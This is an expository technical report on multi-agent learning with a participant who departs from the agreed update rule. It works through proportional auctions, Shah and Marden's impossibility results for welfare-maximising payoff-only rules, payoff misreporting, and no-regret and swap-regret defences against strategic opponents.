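# How multi-agent learning behaves when one participant does not follow the agreed update rule

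## Prescribed update rules and the participant who departs from them

Multi-agent learning is the study of decision makers who repeatedly act alongside one another and adjust what they do based on what happened before. They may be people, firms, programs or machines. Each one's results depend on what the others do, so the conditions each learner faces keep changing as the others learn.

Engineers use multi-agent learning to run systems that nobody can control centrally. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) gives the example of a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, so the best setting for one depends on the settings of the rest, and engineers lack an accurate model of how the settings determine total power. They can instead install the same small procedure in every turbine, which computes the turbine's next setting from its own past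 settings and power output. For some procedures, there are proofs that the farm ends up, most of the time, at the settings with the highest total power. Nearly all of these proofs assume that every turbine runs the procedure, but a turbine might not, because it is faulty or because its owner prefers a different result.

### The basic terms, in one auction

A repeated game has a fixed set of participants. In each round $t$ every participant $i$ picks an action $a_i(t)$, all at the same moment, and then receives a payoff $u_i(a(t))$ that depends on everybody's actions. The next round repeats the same game. An update rule is the procedure that turns what a participant has observed into its next action:

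$$a_i(t) = F_i(\text{what } i \text{ observed before round } t),$$

where $F_i$ may involve chance. A deviator is a participant whose $F_i$ is not the prescribed one.

Update rules differ in the information they use. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) defines a rule as uncoupled if it uses the participant's own payoff function and the history of everyone's play, but not the other participants' payoff functions. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the participant's own past actions and the resulting payoffs, as the wind-farm procedure does.

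The running example is an auction that divides a resource in proportion to bids. Network engineers know it as the Kelly mechanism, and Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, apply it to wireless bandwidth. Economists study the same game as a Tullock contest. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, point to Bitcoin mining, where a miner's expected reward is proportional to the computing effort it pays for. Take two bidders, who value the whole resource at $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 1$. Each earns value times share, minus its bid:

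$$u_i = v_i\,\frac{b_i}{b_1+b_2} - b_i .$$

The numbers below for this auction are original arithmetic from that formula, unless the sentence names a source.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of bids $(b_1^*, b_2^*)$ from which neither bidder gains by changing only its own bid. For bidder 1, and likewise for bidder 2,

$$u_1(b_1^*, b_2^*) \ge u_1(b_1, b_2^*) \quad \text{for every other bid } b_1 .$$

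To find the equilibrium, we take the slope of each bidder's payoff with respect to its own bid, which is $2b_2/(b_1+b_2)^2 - 1$ for bidder 1 and $b_1/(b_1+b_2)^2 - 1$ for bidder 2. Each payoff curve bends downwards, so a bidder's best bid is where its slope is zero. Setting both slopes to zero gives $2b_2 = (b_1+b_2)^2 = b_1$, so bidder 1 bids twice as much as bidder 2. Substituting $b_1 = 2b_2$ gives $2b_2 = 9b_2^2$, so $b_2 = 2/9$ and $b_1 = 4/9$. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a general formula for equilibrium bids that yields the same pair, and Elkind and colleagues note that contests of this type have only one equilibrium.

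Bidder 1 therefore gets two thirds of the resource and earns $4/3 - 4/9 = 8/9$. Bidder 2 gets one third and earns $1/3 - 2/9 = 1/9$. The seller collects $2/3$.

Welfare is the sum of payoffs, $W(a) = \sum_i u_i(a)$, so it depends on whether the seller is included. The two bidders together earn 1. Adding the seller's revenue brings the total to $5/3$, against a possible 2 if bidder 1 received the whole resource. Equilibrium play therefore achieves five sixths of the maximum welfare. This is consistent with the proof in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) that strategic bidders for a single resource always achieve at least three quarters of the maximum.

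How would two bidders who do not know each other's values get there? One standard update rule is gradient bidding. Each bidder computes the slope of its own payoff at the current bids and moves a small step in that direction:

$$b_i(t+1) = b_i(t) + \eta\left(\frac{v_i\, b_j(t)}{(b_1(t)+b_2(t))^2} - 1\right),$$

where $j$ is the other bidder and $\eta$ is the step size. Start both bids at 0.5 with $\eta = 0.2$. Bidder 1's slope is $2(0.5)/1 - 1 = 0$, so it stays put. Bidder 2's slope is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so it drops to 0.4. In the next round the slopes are about $-0.012$ and $-0.383$, and the bids fall to 0.498 and 0.323.

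| Updates made | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.611 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.323 | 0.714 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.448 | 0.220 | 0.893 | 0.109 |
| Equilibrium | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

Convergence here depends partly on the steps being small. Elkind and colleagues report that when bidders differ and each jumps straight to its best reply every round, bids in many such contests never settle, whereas small moves towards the best reply reach equilibrium.

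Regret is a way of scoring a rule without reference to equilibrium. It is the gap between what a participant earned over $T$ rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others:

$$\text{Reg}_T = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b,\, b_j(t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b_i(t),\, b_j(t)).$$

If bidder 2 bid 0.5 for ten rounds against a rival bidding 0.5, it would earn nothing. A steady bid of 0.207 would have earned 0.086 a round, so its regret is 0.86. A rule is no-regret if $\text{Reg}_T/T$ goes to zero whatever the others do. Gradient bidding is no-regret if the step size shrinks at the right pace and bids stay between a positive minimum and a budget. For this case, Ben Mazziane and colleagues cite a bound on total regret that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. They also cite Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009), who show that if every bidder uses a no-regret rule,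 not necessarily the same one, each bidder's average payoff approaches its equilibrium payoff. This result covers the running example.

The last term is the Stackelberg outcome, in which one participant commits first to its best fixed strategy and the other responds optimally. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) writes the leader's payoff as

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\ \max_{\beta \in BR(\alpha)} u_{\text{leader}}(\alpha, \beta),$$

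where $\alpha$ is the leader's strategy and $BR(\alpha)$ the set of best responses to it. As Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out, $V$ is never lower than what the leader gets in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher; bidder 1, for instance, could beat 8/9 by committing to a bid somewhat above 4/9. They also show that, under mild conditions, a participant facing a no-regret learner can secure close to $V$ per round simply by holding to one well-chosen strategy. That makes $V$ the natural first estimate of what a self-interested deviator can take.

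### Kinds of deviator

A participant can depart from the update rule without pursuing any objective. Shah and Marden call a participant stubborn if it always plays the same action, and confused if it picks an action uniformly at random in every round. Either behaviour could be a deliberate strategy, but a jammed controller could also produce it.

A participant can also run the right rule with the wrong settings, such as a larger step size. The effect depends on the rule. Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that gradient bidders with logarithmic values (each doubling of the share is worth the same amount) still reach the same equilibrium when their step sizes differ by constant factors, provided the steps shrink suitably over time. In the welfare-seeking algorithm that Shah and Marden study, a participant who changes one parameter gives its own payoff extra weight in the total that the group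 ends up maximising.

A participant that misreports its payoffs applies the agreed rule, with the agreed settings, to payoffs that are not its own. Someone else may choose these false payoffs. Díaz-García and colleagues analyse a coordinator who sets the valuations on which its subordinate bidders act, to win a larger share against an outside rival. When the coordinator has two subordinates and cannot drive out the rival, it does best to give each subordinate a valuation proportional to the square root of that subordinate's cost per unit of bid. If the two costs are equal, it does best to give both subordinates its true valuation.

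A more ambitious participant knows, or has guessed, the others' rule and plans against it. Deng and colleagues call this player the optimizer. It chooses its actions partly to shape what the learner will do many rounds later.

The last kind of deviator is the Byzantine participant of distributed computing, which designers assume can do anything, including send different false messages to different neighbours. This worst-case assumption does not depend on motive, and a guarantee against Byzantine behaviour covers every other kind of deviator. Showing that nobody gains by deviating is a much narrower guarantee, because it does not cover faults such as a jammed controller.

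### Three questions that look like one

Calling a system robust to a deviator can mean that the other participants still converge, that they converge to the same outcome as they would have without the deviator, or that they end up no worse off. A system can be robust in one sense but not another within a single experiment.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues simulated ten bidders with identical logarithmic values and mixed two update rules among them. In the 90/10 mixtures, one bidder followed a different rule from the other nine. When nine bidders used gradient updates and one always jumped to its best reply, bids appeared to settle, but not at the Nash equilibrium. With the roles reversed, the lone gradient bidder's bids kept oscillating while the other nine stayed comparatively steady. Across all the mixtures, average payoffs lay between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the equilibrium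 payoff of roughly 0.655. One differing bidder was therefore enough to prevent convergence to equilibrium, but it made almost no difference to anybody's average payoff. All the bidders were using sensible rules to pursue ordinary payoffs, so the result is no evidence about a deviator who sets out to exploit the others.

A departure from the rule can even help the other participant. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Shah and Marden analyse, a participant stuck on the cooperative action leaves the other one better off than full compliance would, although welfare falls. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on whose payoffs are counted. If both bidders in the auction shade their bids by the same proportion, their shares stay the same and their joint payoff rises, but the seller receives less.

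### Why nobody sees the rule itself

Each participant runs its update rule on its own hardware, and the others see only limited evidence of it. A bidder in the repeated auction may learn only the sum of the other bids. A turbine following a completely uncoupled rule observes only its own output. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) states the usual assumption for uncoupled learners, which is that players don't know what the others want or how they learn.

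An observer who saw every action still might not be able to identify a participant's program, because many programs produce the same actions. Gradient bidding would produce bidder 2's first move in the table, from 0.5 to 0.4, with either a value of 1 and a step size of 0.2 or a value of 1.5 and a step size of 0.4. The second move would distinguish the two cases (0.323 against 0.370), but only for an observer who already knew that bidder 2 was using gradient bidding with a constant step. A program that read its bids from a stored list could reproduce either path.

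In some cases, others cannot tell from a participant's actions whether it has departed from the prescribed rule, however long they watch. Doubling a gradient bidder's step size has the same effect on its actions as doubling all its payoffs, an equivalence that Ben Mazziane and colleagues use in their convergence proof. Shah and Marden rely on a similar equivalence for misreports, in which a participant who feeds altered payoffs into the prescribed rule generates the same process as an honest participant who really has those payoffs. They conclude that complete uncoupledness may be too restrictive for robustness, since players cannot "detect" a deviant.

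Researchers have responded to the problem in five ways.

- Shah and Marden accept that welfare-maximising learning from one's own payoffs alone is fragile, and suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination.
- Others would give each learner a non-manipulable rule, so that an opponent gains nothing by varying its strategy over time instead of fixing it; this is where swap regret, a stricter relative of regret, comes in.
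- The tradition that grew out of fault-tolerant computing takes bad participants for granted and has the honest ones discard or outvote suspect contributions.
- Economists and mechanism designers try to make compliance the most profitable choice, as in *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012), which looks for update rules that are themselves in equilibrium and remain so after early mistakes.
- Cryptographers and system builders would have each participant prove that it executed the prescribed rule.

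## The case that learning from one's own payoffs alone cannot be made robust

The pessimistic view of payoff-only learning rests on proofs. In October 2026, Shah and Marden worked out what happens under a completely uncoupled rule that provably maximises welfare when everyone follows it, if one participant does something else. They then showed that much of the resulting problem occurs with any rule of this kind, so a better design would not remove it.

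### A rule built on moods

Marden, Young and Pao designed the rule for systems such as wind farms and presented it in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (2011; journal version Marden, Pao and Young 2014). They adapted it from a rule in Pradelski and Young's *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* that finds the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare. The adapted rule finds the action profile (the list of everyone's actions) with the highest welfare, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

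Each participant stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A small number $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of randomness, and a constant $c$, at least as large as the number of participants $N$, makes experiments rare. A round goes as follows.

1. A content participant repeats its baseline action with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$. Otherwise it experiments, picking one of its other actions at random. A discontent participant picks among all its actions at random.
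2. If a content participant played its baseline action and received its baseline payoff, nothing changes.
3. In every other case, the action just played and the payoff $u$ just received become the new baseline. The participant is then content with probability $\varepsilon^{b(1-u)}$ and discontent otherwise.

The constant $b$ lies between 0 and 1, and the original rule has $b=1$. For example, with two participants, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, a content participant experiments on average once in 10,000 rounds. It accepts a new payoff of 0.8 with probability 40%, 0.5 with probability 10%, and 0 with probability 1%. The probabilities in this example are this report's own calculations.

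Why should this maximise the sum of payoffs, when no participant ever observes the sum? Suppose everyone is discontent. For the group to settle on a profile $a$, each participant has to accept its payoff there. If they all do so in the same round, the probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{\,1-u_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,N - W(a)} .$$

Welfare appears in the exponent, so the group settles more easily on a profile with high welfare. It leaves a settled profile only after an experiment, and experiments are about equally rare at every profile. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends most of its time at profiles with the highest welfare.

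Stochastic stability makes "most of its time" precise. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there stays above zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. As *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) explains for a different learning process, for any share below 100%, small enough noise keeps the process in the stable states for at least that share of the time.

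Shah and Marden use a Prisoner's Dilemma as their running example. Participant 1 chooses the row, participant 2 chooses the column, and participant 1's payoff is listed first.

| | 2 plays A | 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| 1 plays B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Each participant earns more from B whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation at (A, A) has the highest welfare. With $b=1$, the exponent for settling at (A, A) is $2 - 1 = 1$, compared with 1.2 for either profile in which only one participant plays A and 1.6 for (B, B). Only (A, A), which has the lowest exponent, is stochastically stable.

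The proof assumes the game is interdependent, meaning that any group of participants, whatever everyone is currently doing, can change the payoff of at least one participant outside the group. This allows discontent to spread. If participant 1 tries B and becomes content with its payoff of 0.8, participant 2's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, so participant 2 almost certainly becomes discontent and starts playing at random. That changes participant 1's payoff, and soon both are searching again. If discontent didn't spread, participant 1 could keep a gain made at participant 2's expense.

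Marden and colleagues give an example in which discontent does not spread. The row participant gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column participant does. The column participant gets 3/4 at (B, B), 1/4 at (A, A) and 0 otherwise. Welfare is highest at (B, B), yet (A, A) is stochastically stable, because nothing the column participant does when discontent changes the row participant's payoff. A wind farm in a steady wind seems to have the same problem. If wakes travel only downwind, the rearmost turbine affects no other turbine, so the farm fails the condition that the guarantee requires. The original guarantee may therefore cover less than its motivating example suggests, even when every participant follows the update rule.

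### A participant that ignores its payoffs

Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) had already studied confused and stubborn participants in *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*. They showed that, under certain conditions, a single such participant can significantly alter the long-run behaviour of a whole population. Their test of robustness was whether the profile that is stable when everyone complies still describes what the other participants do. Shah and Marden put both types among participants running the welfare-maximising rule.

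A confused participant leaves all the others discontent in every stochastically stable state. Its random actions keep changing the payoff of at least one other participant, who becomes discontent and also acts at random, and the disturbance spreads to the rest through interdependence. In the long run, the group plays every action profile equally often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each participant an average payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 under full compliance. Participant 2 could have averaged 0.5 against the same random opponent by always playing B. Part of its loss therefore comes from its own rule, which restarts the search whenever a payoff changes, even if the change carries no information.

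Randomness alone does not prevent welfare-maximising learning. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that, in interdependent games subject to independent random disturbances, the stable states of its rule are still ones where everyone is content and welfare is highest. In that setting, the noise comes from outside and every participant follows the rule. Designers cannot, in general, treat a confused participant as another outside disturbance since, as Shah and Marden note, in some interdependent games no completely uncoupled rule leads the other participants to the profile with the highest expected total payoff for themselves.

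A stubborn participant lets the others settle, but possibly in the wrong place. If participant 1 always plays A in the Prisoner's Dilemma, participant 2 is in effect alone, choosing between 0.5 and 0.8. It settles on B, and welfare falls from 1 to 0.8. At least participant 2 gains from this. In a three-participant game that Shah and Marden construct, the compliant participants lose heavily as a group. These are the payoffs when participant 3 plays B:

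| Actions of 1 and 2 | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

When participant 3 plays A, welfare never exceeds 0.2, and participant 1 gets 0.1 if its action matches participant 2's and 0 if it doesn't. When everyone follows the agreed update rule, the group settles on (A, B, B), with a welfare of 1.

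Now suppose participant 3 is stuck on B, the action it would play in that best profile. Participant 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever participant 2 does. Participant 2's discontent can no longer affect participant 1, so participant 1 settles on B. The group ends at (B, B, B). Participants 1 and 2 together earn 0.2 instead of 0.9, and participant 3 drops from 0.1 to 0. A stubborn participant can cause these losses even while playing the right action, because the others needed it to be able to change its action.

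Shah and Marden prove that, with one stubborn participant, no completely uncoupled rule leads the group to maximum welfare in every finite interdependent game, even if the stubborn action belongs to a welfare-maximising profile. Nor does any such rule always achieve the more modest goal of maximising the total payoff of the remaining participants.

The proof compares the game above with an otherwise identical game in which (A, B, B) pays 0, 0 and 0.1 instead of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. With participant 3 stuck on B, a robust rule would have to lead participant 1 to A in the original game. In the second game, A no longer has any advantage, and the rule would have to lead participant 1 to B. But participant 1 receives 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games. Its rule uses only its own actions and payoffs, so it must behave identically in both games and lead to the wrong action in at least one.

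The theorem also covers a confused participant, but that part gives weaker support to the case against learning from one's own payoffs alone. A participant that plays B half the time cannot settle into a profile where it always plays A, so no rule could fully maximise welfare, however much information it used.

### A participant that wants more

A self-interested deviator gains little by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If participant 1 always plays B (defect), participant 2 earns 0 by cooperating and 0.2 by playing B, so it also settles on B and participant 1 gets 0.2. To reach its maximum of 0.8, participant 1 has to get participant 2 to keep cooperating while participant 1 defects.

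Changing one parameter can be enough. The constant $b$ controls how fussy a participant is. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raising $b$ from 1/2 to 1 cuts the probability of accepting a payoff of 0.5 from 32% to 10%, and that of accepting 0.8 only from 63% to 40%. Shah and Marden prove that if participant $j$ uses $b_j$ while the others use $b$, the group ends up maximising

$$\sum_{i \neq j} u_i(a) + \frac{b_j}{b}\,u_j(a).$$

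With $b = 1/2$ and $b_1 = 1$, participant 1's payoff counts double. The profile (B, A) then scores $0 + 2(0.8) = 1.6$ and (A, A) scores $0.5 + 2(0.5) = 1.5$, so the group settles on (B, A) and participant 2 gets nothing. The other parameter, $c$, does not affect where the group settles as long as $c \ge N$.

A designer could respond by giving everybody $b = 1$, the highest value that the rule allows. Within the permitted range, a deviator could then only reduce its own weight. But a deviator need not respect that range. With $b_1 = 2$, participant 1's rule still produces valid probabilities, and the exponent for settling on (B, A) is $1(1) + 2(0.2) = 1.4$, against $1(0.5) + 2(0.5) = 1.5$ for (A, A). The same proof method then gives (B, A) as the only stable profile. (This extension is original arithmetic; Shah and Marden keep to the permitted range.)

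They turn instead to a different rule for the deviator, inspired by the one from Pradelski and Young. It keeps the moods and baselines but changes when the deviator is satisfied:

- When content, the deviator never experiments. Even if its payoff $u$ hasn't changed, though, it becomes discontent with probability $\varepsilon^{\Phi(u)}$, where $\Phi$ rises with the payoff.
- When discontent, or when its payoff changes, it becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{\Psi(u)}$, where $\Psi$ falls as the payoff rises.

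So the deviator quickly abandons anything mediocre and holds on to what it likes. Shah and Marden prove that in every finite interdependent game, with suitable $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, the group settles only on profiles that give the deviator its maximum payoff. For the Prisoner's Dilemma they use

$$\Phi(u) = \frac{2}{1+e^{7-10u}}, \qquad \Psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{10u-7}} .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a deviator earning 0.5 from mutual cooperation becomes discontent about once in three rounds, compared with about once in 840 when it earns 0.8. Cooperation collapses almost as soon as it forms, and both participants go back to searching. Eventually they play (B, A) and participant 2 accepts its payoff of 0, which it does one time in a hundred. From then on participant 2 is content, because its payoff keeps matching its baseline.

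The deviator earns 0.8, four times the Stackelberg payoff in this game, which is only 0.2 because B is participant 2's best response to any fixed strategy. The deviator can exceed the Stackelberg payoff because the welfare-maximising rule is not a no-regret rule. At (B, A), participant 2 earns 0 in round after round, when playing B would have earned it 0.2.

### Why no welfare-maximising rule escapes

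Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule can both guarantee maximum welfare and leave nobody a reason to deviate. If such a rule leads to maximum welfare in every finite interdependent game, then in at least one game some participant gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule.

The proof doesn't depend on the rule's details, because the deviator, participant 1, runs the same rule and changes only the payoffs it feeds in. Whenever it receives a payoff $u$, it enters $\sigma(u)$ instead, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function it chooses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it can leave 0 unchanged, lower 0.2 to 0.01 and 0.5 to 0.02, and raise 0.8 to 0.9.

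| Profile | True payoffs | True welfare | Payoff that 1 feeds in | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Consider a second game whose real payoffs are the transformed ones, played by two honest participants. Participant 2's payoffs are the same in both games, and participant 1's rule receives the same numbers in both. The rule uses only these numbers, so play is identical in every round of the two games. The second game is still interdependent, because an increasing $\sigma$ never maps two different payoffs to the same number. The rule is therefore guaranteed to reach the highest total in the second game, which is 0.90 at (B, A). Play in the original game also reaches (B, A), where participant 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 and participant 2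 gets 0 instead of 0.5.

The misreport mostly understates the payoff from cooperation. Transformed payoffs must stay below 1, so if 0.5 were left unchanged, (A, A) would still total 1 and nothing could beat it. The misreport also exaggerates 0.8 slightly, to 0.9, to beat (A, B), which would otherwise tie.

The argument is so general because it uses the rule's own guarantee against the group. A rule that reliably finds the best profile for whatever payoffs its participants have will also find the best profile for payoffs that one of them has made up.

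### How far the proofs reach

Both impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that cover every finite interdependent game. A single counterexample is enough to refute such a guarantee, so the theorems don't establish how common counterexamples are. In a game where one profile gives every participant its highest possible payoff, for instance, nobody can gain by steering the group away from that profile.

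Stubbornness is also harmless in some games, at least to the others' total payoff. Shah and Marden point out that the others then behave as if running the rule in a smaller game in which the stubborn participant's action is fixed. If that smaller game is itself interdependent, the original theorem applies to it, and the others maximise their combined payoff. The smaller game in the three-participant example was not interdependent. A designer who knew roughly who affects whom could check this condition in advance.

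A bigger limitation is how long the predicted behavior takes to appear. All the results about the specific rule describe what happens as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and Shah and Marden report no simulations. In the fully compliant Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio of time spent at (A, B) to time spent at (A, A) shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{0.2}$. This factor is still 0.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It falls to 0.01 only when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-10}$, at which a content participant experiments once in $10^{20}$ rounds, or about once in three trillion years at one round a second. The deviator's takeover emerges no faster, since its margin in the corresponding exponent is about 0.19. No real wind farm would run long enough to reach either limit, so the theorems are little help in estimating what a deviator could gain in a year.

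To use its special rule, the deviator also has to know enough to ensure that $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ satisfy two conditions. One involves its highest possible payoff and the number of participants, and the other involves that payoff minus the smallest gap between its payoff levels. But as *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* notes, a participant in this setting starts without full knowledge of even its own payoff function. The deviator could try to estimate these quantities during play, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

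Misreporting payoffs also takes knowledge, and a wrong guess can lower the deviator's own payoff. Suppose the best profile in some game pays both participants 0.5, and a second profile pays the deviator 0 and its partner 0.6. Honest play leads to the first profile, where payoffs total 1. With the $\sigma$ from the table, the first profile scores 0.52 and the second scores 0.6, so play leads to the second and the deviator gets 0 instead of 0.5. The theorem shows that a profitable deviation exists in some game, but it doesn't show that a participant would find it.

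Finally, the theorem about self-interested deviators covers only rules that maximise welfare in every interdependent game. It does not cover Pradelski and Young's rule, which aims for Nash equilibria, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is (B, B), where the two participants earn a total of 0.4 instead of 1. It also does not cover the gradient bidders in the proportional auction, since each uses its rival's bid and pursues only its own payoff.

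### Would communication help?

Shah and Marden suggest that rules may help if they do not rely on interdependence and let participants communicate or coordinate. Their example supports this for stubborn participants. Participant 1 fails because it cannot tell the game from its twin, but participant 2 can, since it receives 0.9 at (A, B, B) in one and 0 in the other. A single honest message from participant 2 would be enough for participant 1 to tell them apart.

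Short messages of this kind seem workable. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), participants pass along one bit, indicating whether they are content, over a network whose members sometimes drop out. Averaged over 50 simulated runs, welfare rose quickly and levelled off near its target, even when some pairs never had a direct link. However, dropping out is a much milder failure than sending a false bit.

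Communication alone does not solve the problem of a self-interested participant, because the argument from transformed payoffs still applies when participants exchange messages. If participant 1 also computes its messages from made-up payoffs, the others receive exactly what an honest participant with those payoffs would have sent, and the group again maximises the wrong total. To prevent this, the others need an independent check on participant 1's payoffs or a way to change what it earns by misreporting them, which is why some protocols add monitoring or payments.

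## The case for learners that cannot be manipulated

Against a no-regret partner, the deviator in Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma would average a payoff of at most about 0.2 a round in the long run, instead of 0.8. This suggests giving each learner an update rule that protects it whatever the others do. But in the same game, two learners protected this way earn 0.2 each instead of 0.5.

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, having no regret is not always enough protection.

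### What an opponent can always secure

Deng and colleagues study one learner facing one opponent. Let $V$ be the opponent's Stackelberg payoff, $\alpha$ the strategy it would commit to, and $b$ the learner's response. The opponent could simply play $\alpha$ in every round and wait for the learner to discover $b$. The difficulty is that the learner may be indifferent between $b$ and some other action, in which case it might never settle on $b$. A small adjustment breaks the tie:

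1. Assume that no mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well as $b$ against everything the opponent could play. Then there is some strategy $\alpha'$ against which $b$ beats each of the other actions by at least a margin $\kappa > 0$.
2. In every round, the opponent plays $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ and $\alpha'$ with probability $\delta$. Against this mixture, $b$ beats every other action by at least $\delta\kappa$.
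3. Each round in which the learner plays something else costs it at least $\delta\kappa$ on average, compared with always playing $b$. Its total regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the number of these rounds does too.
4. In the remaining rounds, the opponent earns $V - \delta\,(V - u(\alpha', b))$ on average, and it can choose $\delta$ as small as it likes.

The opponent needs to know both sides' payoffs, but it doesn't need to know which no-regret rule the learner uses.

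### Earning more by changing strategy midway

Many common no-regret rules let the opponent earn more than $V$. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based rules, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action so far. These include multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total past payoff grows.

Their example is the following game, with the opponent's payoff listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small reward that, in the original, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

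| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't get this outcome by committing to a strategy, because a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Mid. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff isn't positive whether the learner plays Left or Right. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

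Now let the opponent play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. For simplicity, suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals that each action would have earned (original arithmetic):

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | about to switch to Right |
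| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | end of play |

In the first half, the opponent earns nothing, but its play leaves Mid with a large deficit. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best action, but erasing that deficit takes all 500 remaining rounds. Meanwhile, the learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the opponent collects 2 in each. The opponent averages 0.9 a round over the whole game, and this average approaches 1 as the small reward shrinks.

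The same two-phase plan works against every mean-based rule, but finding the best plan is much harder. Deng and colleagues turn it into a problem of steering the learner's running totals, and leave open how to compute the solution. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, cites a later proof by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) that computing a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large games. This gives the learner limited protection, since an opponent can profit from a plan that is far from optimal.

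### Swap regret

The learner in this example has no regret. Its payoffs add up to 0 (50 from the Top rounds, −50 from its last 50 rounds of Left, and nothing from Right), and no fixed action would have earned more. But in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right, the opponent played Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1. Ordinary regret doesn't count these missed gains because it compares the learner only with playing Mid throughout, including the 500 rounds when Mid would have lost heavily.

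Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. If $a^t$ and $b^t$ are the opponent's and learner's actions in round $t$, and $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each of the learner's actions, then

$$\text{SwapReg}_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_L(a^t, \pi(b^t)) - u_L(a^t, b^t) \,\big].$$

Here the best $\pi$ leaves Left alone and replaces Right with Mid, so swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round.

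Blum and Mansour showed how to build a no-swap-regret rule out of ordinary no-regret rules. The learner runs one copy of the ordinary rule for each of its actions. The copy attached to Right weights each round by the learner's probability of playing Right in it, and recommends what to play instead. The learner then chooses probabilities that don't change when it applies all the copies' recommendations. In the example, the copy attached to Right would put most of its weight on Bottom rounds and soon recommend Mid. The opponent's plan would then backfire, earning it −2 a round.

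Deng and colleagues prove that no plan can beat $V$ by more than a vanishing amount per round against a no-swap-regret learner. We can group the rounds by the learner's action and let $\alpha^b$ be the opponent's average strategy in the rounds where the learner played $b$. If the learner has almost no swap regret, $b$ must be close to a best response to $\alpha^b$, because otherwise the learner could have gained substantially by replacing $b$ throughout the group. (Groups containing a negligible share of the rounds don't matter.) The opponent's average payoff in the group is therefore what it would get by committing to $\alpha^b$ and receiving the response $b$, which by definition is at most $V$. Its payoff per round over the whole game is a weighted average of these group averages, so it can exceed $V$ by at most a vanishing amount.

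In some games, ordinary no-regret learning already gives this protection. If the learner has only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret, which is why the example needs three. In constant-sum games, whatever the opponent gains the learner loses, so the learner's guarantee also limits how much the opponent can gain.

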